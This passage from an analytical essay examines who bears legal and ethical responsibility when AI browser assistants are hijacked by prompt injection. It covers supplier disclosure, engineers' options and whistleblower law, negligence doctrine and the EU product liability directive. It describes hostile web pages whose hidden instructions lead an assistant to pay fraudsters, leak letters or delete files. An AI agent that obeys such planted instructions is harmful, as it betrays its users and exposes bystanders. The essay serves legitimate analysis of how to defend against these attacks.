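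| Can fix | The model's training, and any filters that come with it | Permissions, confirmation screens, logs, and its own filters |
| Can stop | Access to the model, or its use for certain purposes | The launch, or any single function |

The start-up should bear most of the responsibility for the launch, because it alone decides to let this model pay bills in this browser. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also leaves it to the application to limit what the model can do, however robust the model becomes. A start-up that sets no such limits can't defend itself by pointing to the model's weakness.

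A deployer can only plan for a weakness it knows about. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may never reach the deployer. Suppliers keep information to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several parts work together, as when a start-up connects a model to a bank account.

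So before the start-up builds anything, the supplier should tell it how often attacks succeed and under what conditions, including how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and which safeguards were switched on. A good test result that depends on filters in the supplier's own browser extension is of little use to a customer who rents the model without those filters. The supplier should also name uses for which it considers the model unsuitable. It need not publish working attacks, but it could let customers run them in confidence.

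Disclosure has to continue after the sale. Suppose the supplier replaces the model with a version that is better in most respects, but the assistant now obeys 3 hostile pages in 100 instead of 1. If the start-up knew about the change, it could repeat its test on 500 pages and would probably notice the problem, with about 15 hijackings instead of 5. If the supplier doesn't announce the change, the start-up may first learn of it from its customers. The supplier should therefore announce new versions and keep the old one available long enough for a retest.

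Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give the firms that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A known tendency to follow strangers' instructions is surely a limitation. But the annex that lists the minimum contents covers items such as intended tasks, licence terms and training data, and does not mention attack success rates, so a supplier could probably fill in every item without giving its customers the figure they most need.

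The start-up also has to keep the supplier informed, because it will often be the first to see a new attack and the supplier may have thousands of other customers with the same weakness. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities they find in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, although it is uncertain whether a rented model counts as a component.

A supplier with thousands of customers can't inspect every product, so it would be unreasonable to blame it for each careless one. It can ask more of customers who want to connect the model to payments or medical records. If the start-up asked about hijacking and the supplier answered misleadingly, much of the responsibility returns to the supplier. Contracts often make the customer responsible for security. Such a clause may determine which firm pays, though product liability law has its own rules for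 component makers. It can't remove either firm's obligations to the people whose letters are in the mailbox, because they never signed it.

### What an engineer can do about a serious flaw

The engineer who ran the browser company's tests has several options, and the mildest are usually the most useful. She should start with a dated record of what she tested, how many pages she used, how often the assistant was hijacked, what it could have done in each case, and what she recommends. She should keep the record in the company's system, because taking copies home may breach her duty of confidentiality and give the company a reason to dismiss her.

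The engineer should then send her report to someone who can stop the launch and ask for a written decision. That person then has to accept the risk in their own name or do something about it. If her manager doesn't act on the report, she can take it to the head of security, the lawyers or the board. She may lose some goodwill by doing this, but far less than she would by taking any of the steps that follow.

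The natural next step is for the engineer to refuse to sign off. Refusing works better if several people do it or if the company's rules require approval from the person who ran the tests. She should not compromise by approving the release "subject to monitoring", because people will later remember that as approval.

Some engineers resist more quietly, by stalling. Widder and Nafus interviewed a woman whose client had asked her team to track the movements of garment workers. She had watched videos of them working from six in the morning until nine at night, and feared that the system would report anyone who took a break. The team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. It is easy to sympathise with them, but stalling is a poor way to deal with a security flaw because it leaves no record, so the next team can pick up the project without learning why it stopped.

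An engineer is justified in reporting to an outside authority when the harm is serious and people inside the organisation have had a fair chance to act but haven't. If the flaw is in a rented model, telling the supplier may also be worthwhile, since it can restrict the use or repair other customers' products. She would need to check that her contract allows this. Going to the press is harder to justify while a regulator might still act.

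An engineer who resigns ends her own part in the release, but her resignation removes the person who understands the flaw best and warns nobody unless she says why she left. Resigning makes most sense if staying would mean signing something false or misleading users. Many people can't realistically resign, particularly if their right to live in the country depends on the job, and it would be wrong to treat resignation as a duty of every conscientious engineer.

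### Legal protection for reporting

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the best-known American law specifically protecting employees of AI companies. It applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, or punish them for doing so. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

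The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of contributing, in certain listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. At $500 each, it would take over two million fraudulent payments in one incident to cause that much damage. The engineer at the browser company is unlikely to qualify, and if her employer is a start-up that rents its model, it probably isn't a frontier developer anyway.

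She may do better under California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of state or federal law. If the company advertises the assistant as safe while its own tests show otherwise, she could plausibly report deceptive advertising. If it releases a weak product without claiming it is safe, it is less clear which law it has broken. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter on the right to warn about AI, arguing that ordinary protections concern illegal conduct and that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

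A federal bill would partly fill the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. If it became law, a court would still have to decide whether drained bank accounts and leaked letters endanger public safety.

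The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU rules on product safety, network security and personal data, among other fields, and lets people report to an authority without first complaining to their employer. From August 2026 it also covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or an authority has failed to act. As the Cyber Resilience Act's main rules come into force, European engineers should find it easier to identify the rule that a careless release breaks.

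### Do duties on employees let the firm off?

One may object that this puts the burden on the wrong people. The engineer did not choose the launch date, and she can lose her job for complaining about it. If her profession requires her to prevent unsafe releases, the company can treat her silence as consent and her signature as proof that it took care. After an accident, it can dismiss her without changing its procedures.

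This is a serious worry, and the interviews give it some support. Widder and Nafus found engineers filling in ethics questionnaires about products and business plans they had no authority over. Deng and colleagues describe organisations in regulated fields that made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. A company can easily do the same with security by having an engineer tick a box on a form, which then records that somebody was responsible.

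Removing the employee's duties would not help users, because the company learns about most flaws from its employees. It is better to limit each person's duties to what is in their power. The engineer has to test honestly, report what she finds and refuse to sign anything she believes is false, but she does not have to guarantee that the company listens. A junior employee may be at fault for not speaking up, but that doesn't excuse executives who should have asked.

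An engineer's signature on a release should count against her only if she was free to withhold it. She was free if she had the time and information to judge, if refusing would have delayed the launch, and if she would not have suffered for it. Otherwise, the signature shows only that the company consulted her, and responsibility for the release stays with the people who could have stopped it.

Companies can also organise themselves so that fewer people face this choice. According to *What's my role?*, Thompson proposes creating additional oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different entities. At the browser company, the executive whose bonus depends on the launch date would not also judge whether 1 hijacking in 100 is acceptable. But an oversight committee could divide responsibility among even more people, and executives might start to substitute its approval for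 their own judgement. A company can reduce these risks by giving the committee a veto but leaving the release decision to one named executive, who must read the engineer's report and answer it in writing.

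## When releasing a flawed system is negligent

An executive who reads the engineer's report and launches the assistant anyway may have to defend that decision in court. Where no contract settles who pays for a hijacking, the victim will usually claim negligence, meaning that the company caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Courts have decided few such claims about learned systems. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026 to set out how it expects existing law to apply. The statement does not bind courts, but a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects it to be highly influential.

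### Where knowledge of a flaw enters the claim

A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care (the level of caution the law expects), that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable.

Knowledge of a flaw helps to establish the duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a taskforce's example of a developer that sells software to help radiologists read scans. The developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The browser company is in a similar position, because it has measured the hijackings and its users can't see hidden instructions. The taskforce thinks a duty is unlikely when a general-purpose model causes harm in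 a use that its developer could not foresee. That would protect a start-up's supplier more than the start-up, though a supplier that advertises its model for browser assistants could hardly argue that this use was unforeseeable.

Breach depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, so refusing to test does not protect a firm. A measured failure rate does make a breach easier to prove, because it shows that the firm could weigh the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, Kingston (2018) writes that vendors have a well-established duty to tell buyers about known flaws. He cites an American case in which a drug manufacturer was liable for failing to warn of a side effect even though the regulator had passed the drug as safe.

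Knowledge matters less to causation. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. A company that knew about a flaw and didn't fix it isn't liable for money the user would have lost anyway. Kingston points out that causation is easier to prove when a system acts than when it recommends, because no other person makes a decision in between. A maker therefore runs a greater legal risk with an assistant that pays a fraudster than with one that recommends the fraudster's shop.

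Negligence requires damage, so a flaw that nobody exploits gives nobody a claim, however careless the release. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, the taskforce's draft treated the analysis of physical and economic loss as essentially the same. But courts have traditionally been slower to compensate purely financial loss, and often ask whether the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's interests. A company that invites users to connect their bank accounts has probably taken on that responsibility. People whose messages are in a user's mailbox have a weaker claim, because they never dealt with the company and negligence law does not usually compensate distress alone. They may have to rely on privacy or data-protection law instead.

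### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), where he had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted the barge's lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barge broke loose.

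Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, that is, if it would have cost less than the expected harm. Few precautions remove a danger entirely, so the useful comparison is with the harm that each one prevents. For the browser assistant, the company owes a precaution if

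B < N × (p₀ − p₁) × L

where N is the number of hostile pages that users meet in a year, p₀ and p₁ are the attack success rates without and with the precaution, and L is the loss from one successful attack.

Suppose a million users each meet one hostile page a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the user $300. The expected loss is 10,000 × $300, or $3 million a year. A confirmation step costing $2 million a year would cut the success rate to 0.2%, because users would still approve one fraudulent payment in five. The expected loss would fall to $600,000, so the company would prevent $2.4 million of harm for $2 million and has a duty to add the step. It has no duty to add a second measure that would cost another $1 million a year and cut the rate to 0.1%, because that would prevent only another $300,000 of harm.

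The company has to assess the two measures separately. Together they cost $3 million and prevent $2.7 million of harm, so a company that assessed them as a package would wrongly conclude that it had no duty to adopt either. A defendant could abuse a combined assessment by bundling a sensible precaution with an extravagant one and arguing that the total cost exceeds the harm prevented.

Removing the payment function is also a precaution, and its cost includes what users lose by having to pay their bills themselves. If the function is worth $5 a year to each of the million users, removing it would cost them $5 million to prevent the remaining $600,000 of losses, so the company may keep it. If it is worth only 50 cents to each user, removing it would cost them $500,000, and the company should take it out.

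### When attacks grow after release

If attackers make hostile pages ten times as common, the second measure prevents $3 million of harm instead of $300,000, so the company now has a duty to take it, even though the assistant's design and failure rate have not changed. Hand similarly wrote that the danger in the harbour varied "with the place and time" and was greater if a storm threatened or other vessels were constantly moving about.

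The company can calculate before launch when the second measure will become worthwhile. The measure prevents an expected loss of 0.1% of $300, or 30 cents, on each hostile page, so it pays for itself once users meet more than about 3.3 million hostile pages a year. If the number of these pages starts at a rate of one million a year and doubles every six months, it will pass that level in a little over ten months. A measure that takes a year to build would arrive too late, so the company should start work on it at launch and keep counting hostile pages.

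Courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time, so a company isn't to blame at launch for a growth in danger that nobody could have expected. But a company can expect the danger to grow if its assistant pays bills, because this gives criminals a reason to write more hostile pages, and every new user makes those pages more profitable. The company also keeps running the service after launch, so it can become negligent if it continues unchanged after the danger has grown.

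The taskforce suggests that a developer that has actively issued updates to reduce risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. It relies on *Tulip Trading*, a 2023 case in which the English Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who controlled cryptocurrency software owed duties to the cryptocurrency's owners. This seems to reward developers who never issue updates. A&O Shearman replies that such a developer might owe the duty anyway, and would then be in breach for failing to update and face more claims because more people would suffer losses. The reply is convincing for a browser assistant, since its maker would find it very hard to deny a duty to its own users.

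### Objections to the formula

Companies rarely know the probabilities. The 1% estimate comes from only 500 test pages, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. A confirmation step that stops four attacks in five would prevent about $0.7 million of harm at the lowest rate and $5.5 million at the highest, so the company would have a duty to add it only if the true rate is high enough. The result also depends on how carefully users read the confirmation screen. If tired users approve two fraudulent payments in five, the step prevents only $1.8 million of harm at the 1% rate and no longer covers its cost.

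This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the formula to give an exact answer, but Hand didn't use it that way. His opinion contains no figures. He introduced the algebra with "possibly" and decided the case on the crowded harbour, the short January days and the haste of wartime work. He held only that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left open whether the same was true at night. A company can use the formula in the same way, mostly to work out what it needs to find out. Testing a few thousand more pages would cost far less than a mistake about a $2 million precaution. A company that made no estimate has little basis for claiming that a precaution was too expensive.

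The calculation counted $300 for each hijacking but left out harms that have no price, such as leaked letters. Suppose one hijacking in ten also exposes a confidential letter. At the original level of attacks, the second measure would prevent 1,000 hijackings a year, and so 100 leaks. It costs $700,000 more than the financial losses it prevents, so the company should still adopt it if preventing a leak is worth more than $7,000. Nobody can say exactly how much it is worth to prevent the leak of a medical letter, but a company that rejects the measure is in effect valuing it at less than $7,000, and should have to defend that valuation.

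The hardest objection is that the formula adds together costs and benefits that fall on different people. The company saves $1 million by leaving out the second measure, and its users lose $300,000. It could repay them in full and still be $700,000 better off, but negligence law doesn't require this because the company hasn't been negligent. The best defence is that users would ultimately pay for the measure through higher prices. Each would pay $1 a year to save an average of 30 cents, which most people would refuse to do. This defence works fairly well for users, but not for the people who write to them, who bear part of the risk and get none of the convenience.

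English law on workplace safety gives this more weight. Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer whose statutory duty is to do what is reasonably practicable must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The second measure costs a little over three times the financial harm it prevents, so it would be a borderline case under that rule. There is a good argument for applying the same rule to bystanders' letters, but ordinary negligence law doesn't clearly require it.

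### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

Courts don't usually work through such figures. They often begin with what others in the same business do, since a precaution is probably practical if everybody takes it and may not be if nobody does. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) explained why common practice can't be the whole test.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The evening radio forecast would have warned their masters to take shelter. Four other tows had already done so after hearing an earlier, milder forecast. The tugs had radios, but these were the masters' private property and didn't work. Only one towing line on the coast equipped its tugs with receivers. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable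 care, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

The word "available" limits how the case applies to learned systems. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, but nobody can buy a language model that is immune to prompt injection, so the case doesn't make a company negligent merely because its model shares that weakness with everyone else's. It does apply to a company that omits a restriction on payments, because ordinary code can enforce one. Hand also treated the one line that had installed radios as evidence against the rest. If one company keeps its assistant away from banking sites and its rivals don't, a claimant can cite that company's caution against the rivals.

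Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked who would be liable if adversarial examples caused a consumer drone to crash. The question was hard, they argued, because even the best image recogniser makes some errors, and adversarial examples will exist as long as it does. Courts also had no industry standard for telling responsible from negligent development. A vendor might take a model from academic researchers, convert it to another software framework and run it on a commercial cloud, which would make it hard to find the component at fault.

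Courts have more evidence to draw on in 2026, because developers publish attack success rates and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has issued advice on limiting what a manipulated model can do. In *The Engineer's Dilemma*, Naser (2025) reviews the position of construction engineers who use machine learning in situations that building codes don't cover, and expects courts to treat technical guides as evidence of good practice even though they aren't law. A claimant could use the centre's advice as the same kind of evidence. The advice doesn't specify an acceptable rate of hijacking, but a company that connected its model to payments with no limits would have to explain why it ignored it.

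### The Bolam test

English courts give more weight to common practice when the defendant is a professional. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if other doctors disagree. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that the test still applies to clinicians who use AI. Whether software developers could rely on the test depends partly on whether courts regard them as professionals.

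The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho* (1997). As isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* reports, it held that a defendant can be liable despite supporting professional opinion if that opinion isn't reasonable or responsible. In that case, a child died after a doctor failed to attend, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. The hospital's experts had a logical case and the claim failed. Timms' *Clinical Negligence* quotes the judges' view that it will "very seldom be right" to call a competent expert's genuine opinion unreasonable.

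Courts sometimes find a practice negligent even though some professionals accept it. *Bradfield Kay 2019* describes a surgeon's case in which the judge accepted that surgeons held different views on a precaution but found no logical basis for omitting it, because "no good reason has been advanced for not taking this precaution". Surgeons could have defended the omission by showing that the precaution brought its own risks. A software company could likewise argue that constant confirmation screens make users careless. It would have more trouble justifying letting an assistant pay a recipient the user has never heard of.

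### When every competitor ships the same flaw

Suppose every browser assistant on the market follows the instructions on 1 in 100 hostile web pages and can send money to anyone. A company accused of negligence for releasing such an assistant could call its rivals' engineers as witnesses, and all of them could truthfully testify that they would have released it too.

A case that the judges in *Bolitho* relied on suggests this would not be enough. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a Hong Kong law firm handed over a client's money in return for another solicitor's promise to send the property documents later. Almost every solicitor there completed sales this way. The other solicitor disappeared with the money, and the Privy Council found the firm negligent because the danger was foreseeable and the firm could have avoided it without giving up the convenience of the practice.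 As with the assistant, the custom exposed clients to a stranger's fraud, and a simple change would have reduced the risk.

Companies may all omit a precaution because many competent people examined it and found it useless or too burdensome. They may also have copied each other, or each feared losing customers by being the first to slow down. A court should therefore ask for their reasons. Their agreement is strong evidence that omitting a defence was reasonable if they tested it and found that it blocked most legitimate tasks. If nobody tested it, their agreement is almost no evidence either way, however many companies there are.

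In practice, competing products differ more in their safeguards than in the weakness of their underlying models. Most of the agent systems in the April 2026 review ask for approval before certain actions, so a company that launches a payment assistant without any approval step can't defend itself by citing industry custom. Custom is a stronger defense if someone faults the company for omitting a research technique that no commercial product uses. Even then, under *The T.J. Hooper*, the company would have to show that the technique was not yet practical.

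### Proving that the precaution would have worked

A claimant who proves a breach still has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented their loss. This is fairly easy to show for the confirmation step, which stops four attacks in five. The second measure stops only half of the attacks that get past the confirmation step. If hostile pages become ten times as common, omitting the second measure causes 10,000 avoidable hijackings a year, but each victim can prove only an even chance that it would have saved them, and civil courts require more than an even chance. On these figures alone, the company could therefore breach its duty and still win every case.

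The law has an exception for some claims of this kind. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers and couldn't prove whose dust had made them ill. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if its breach had materially increased the risk. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* lists the exception as a possible answer where causation is hard to prove, but A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied it outside personal injury.

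Evidence about the individual attack would be more useful, and the taskforce suggests that experts could produce it by running simulations with different safeguards. If the company has kept the hostile page and the version of the model that read it, an expert can repeat the attack a hundred times with the second measure and a hundred times without it. This may show that the measure nearly always stops this attack, even though it stops only half of all attacks. If the company kept no records, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues urged developers to design systems so that investigators could reconstruct an attack. A company that took care has its own reasons to do this, since the logs may show that it was not at fault.

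### Crimes by someone else

A company can also argue that the thief caused the loss. English law doesn't generally require people to prevent strangers' crimes, and a criminal's independent decision can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI developers with knife makers, who know that some customers will commit violent crimes. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

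The taskforce also considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A hijacked assistant seems to fit both descriptions, since it acts autonomously but on a criminal's instructions. The comparison with knives better fits a fraudster who subscribes to a chatbot and uses it to write deceptive emails. In a hijacking, the criminal exploits a weakness that the maker knew about and takes over a product that someone else bought. The victim was relying on the maker to keep strangers out.

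In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable for the theft because a thief's entry was exactly what he should have guarded against. Similarly, under the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, a third person's crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The only reason to limit an AI assistant's payments to known recipients is that someone may try to steal from its user, so a company that leaves out the limit can't treat the theft as a surprise.

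The company can be negligent even if it didn't foresee the exact wording of the thief's hidden instruction. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* asks whether a reasonable programmer could have predicted the manner of failure, and any programmer in this field can predict that some hidden instruction will lead to a fraudulent payment. Liability is less clear when more steps separate the company's mistake from the harm. If a hijacked assistant leaks a user's holiday dates and a burglar later buys them and empties the house, a court might well decide that the burglary is too remote from the mistake.

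The supplier of a rented model is harder to hold liable. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger, but expects such cases to be rare, and rarer still for general-purpose systems. A&O Shearman finds the knife comparison weaker than the taskforce does, because misuse of a powerful model could cause far more widespread harm. It also mentions *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. A supplier that knows its model follows strangers' orders, and supplies it to a start-up for use with bank accounts, is somewhat like the shipbroker. It could defend itself by showing that it provided good safeguards and told the start-up what those safeguards couldn't stop. In the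 United States the outcome may vary between states, which already disagree about when a seller is liable for enabling gun crimes.

Criminal law may leave a larger gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that when an AI agent commits a crime after a prompt injection, there may be nobody to convict, because the agent has no legal personality and neither its user nor its developer intended or could have predicted what it did. Negligence doesn't require intent, and only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

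Damages may be lower if the user was careless, for example by ignoring clear warnings and approving a payment to an unknown recipient, although Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's view that contributory negligence is "never a complete defence". The company would also have to explain why its product left the decision to a tired user. It can't use this defence against someone whose letter was in the mailbox.

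## When a flawed system is a defective product

Negligence law doesn't make a company repay its users' losses if it took reasonable care, but product liability can. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone at the company was at fault.

Strict product liability removes much of the incentive to refuse to test. If obeying 5 hostile web pages in 100 makes an assistant defective, it is defective whether or not anyone measured the rate. The usual justification for strict liability is that a maker can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers through the price, while a victim bears her whole loss alone. But a maker has to pay only for accidents caused by a defect, and it is hard to say whether a flaw that nobody can remove is a defect.

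### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved forward by one day. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them, and a software update can be a substantial modification. A maker that lets an older AI assistant pay bills could therefore bring it under the directive, unless the maker foresaw the change in its original risk assessment.

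Member states must write the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act, so its list is probably right. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, though the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. A consumer generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so victims in a late state may have to rely on the older law for a while.

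The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles an old argument about whether software is a product. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or on the maker's servers. The directive therefore covers an assistant offered only as a website, which the Cyber Resilience Act ordinarily does not cover. Information is not a product, however, so nobody can claim for the contents of an e-book. The directive may or may not cover a chatbot that wrongly calls a mushroom edible, because its answer is information but a fault in software produced it.

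The supplier of a rented model can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The victim may claim full compensation from either the supplier or the start-up, and no contract between them can reduce what she is owed. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, such as the start-up's decision to connect the model to a bank account.

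### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what a particular buyer expected. They consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can continue to learn, and what cybersecurity rules apply. According to the recitals, a vulnerability can itself make a product defective.

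The browser company might reply that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible, but an English court rejected a similar argument under the 1985 rules in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but could not tell which. The judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public expected clean blood and nobody had told patients otherwise. It did not matter that the blood service could not have avoided the infections. Prompt injection is similar in one respect, since specialists have known about it for years and many buyers have never heard of it.

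Later English judges disagreed about avoidability. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a case about artificial hips, the court held that it could consider a product's benefits and whether a safer design was possible. The Law Commission of England and Wales has proposed non-binding principles for judging whether a product is defective, including weighing its risks against its benefits. According to Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026), the Commission also wants British law to cover software and AI, but its final recommendations are not due until late 2027.

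This disagreement matters a great deal for the page summariser, which is useful and mostly harmless but has a flaw its maker can't remove. It matters less for the assistant that pays bills, because the company could have avoided most of the danger by limiting payments.

The recitals also let a court treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a learned system are more alike than units of a pacemaker, so a finding that one version of the assistant is defective might help everyone who used that version.

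### How the directive helps claimants with proof

A user who has lost her family photographs rarely knows what her assistant read beforehand. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the results of its hijacking tests. The company may also have to compile new documents from the information it holds. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.

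The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If she proves a defect and her damage is of a kind it typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In especially complex cases, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she does not have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

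The directive also makes it less necessary for the victim to prove that a particular safeguard would have protected her. The defect can be the assistant's tendency to follow instructions from strangers, in which case she only has to link her loss to that weakness.

A competitor that never tested its system still has some advantage, because it has no failure rate to disclose and an order to compile existing information does not oblige it to run new experiments. A court might respond by presuming a defect more readily, but the directive does not require that.

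Germany has gone further for products built on rented models. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) describes a parliamentary hearing in April at which the consumer federation wanted stronger rights to evidence. The chamber of commerce worried about trade secrets and warned that the reform could make products more expensive. The law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that Germany had the power to require disclosure from third parties. Parliament imposed the requirement anyway, A&O Shearman reports, so a German court can ask a model's supplier for evidence in a case against the start-up. The supplier may still withhold trade secrets, and its refusal doesn't create a presumption against the start-up. Finland and Sweden plan to make one of the presumptions easier to obtain, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter national rules.

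### Security updates and attackers

Makers could traditionally avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after the product left their hands. The new directive largely removes this defence for software, because a maker that can send updates still controls the product. Such a maker can't use the defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

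The recitals state that the directive imposes no obligation to supply updates. A company may stop supporting its assistant without breaking this law, but it may have to pay for the damage that follows. If attackers find a new way to hijack the assistant two years after launch, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the assistant was safe when it was sold. It has a stronger defence if it offered a repair and the user negligently failed to install it. A better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

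The maker is also less able to avoid liability by blaming an attacker than it would be in negligence. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim when a defect also contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. The claimant must still prove the defect or rely on a presumption of it. A successful attack does not show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, just as a safe is not necessarily defective because a patient burglar can open it.

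### A defence for flaws that nobody could have found

Article 11 excuses a maker that proves the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whatever the maker knew, so a maker can't excuse itself by proving that its staff had not read the research. Knowledge gained after launch also counts for as long as the maker controls the product.

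The defence covers flaws that nobody could have discovered. It does not protect a maker that found a flaw but could not repair it. The browser company's own testers discovered the hijackings, and researchers had publicly described the general weakness years earlier.

Eversheds Sutherland notes that the test is specific to the product and defect in question. The company could therefore try to define the defect narrowly, as vulnerability to the exact wording an attacker used, which nobody could have discovered beforehand. But this definition would make almost every software flaw undiscoverable, since attackers keep changing their methods. In the blood case, the judge refused the defence on similar facts, because doctors knew that infected bags existed even though they could not identify them. The defence might still protect a maker from liability for a kind of attack that no researcher had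 imagined.

Some countries don't allow even that. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, and Hungary limits it for medicines.

### Losses that the directive does not cover

The directive has a large gap in its coverage of browser assistants. It provides compensation only for death and personal injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give anyone a claim.

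| What a hijacked assistant does | Is there a claim if the assistant is defective? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs that have no back-up | Yes |
| Deletes files used partly for work | No |
| Switches off the heating, so that pipes burst at home | Yes |
| Pays a fraudster from the user's bank account | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks a friend's confidential letter | Not for the leak itself, though possibly for a medically recognised psychological illness that it causes |

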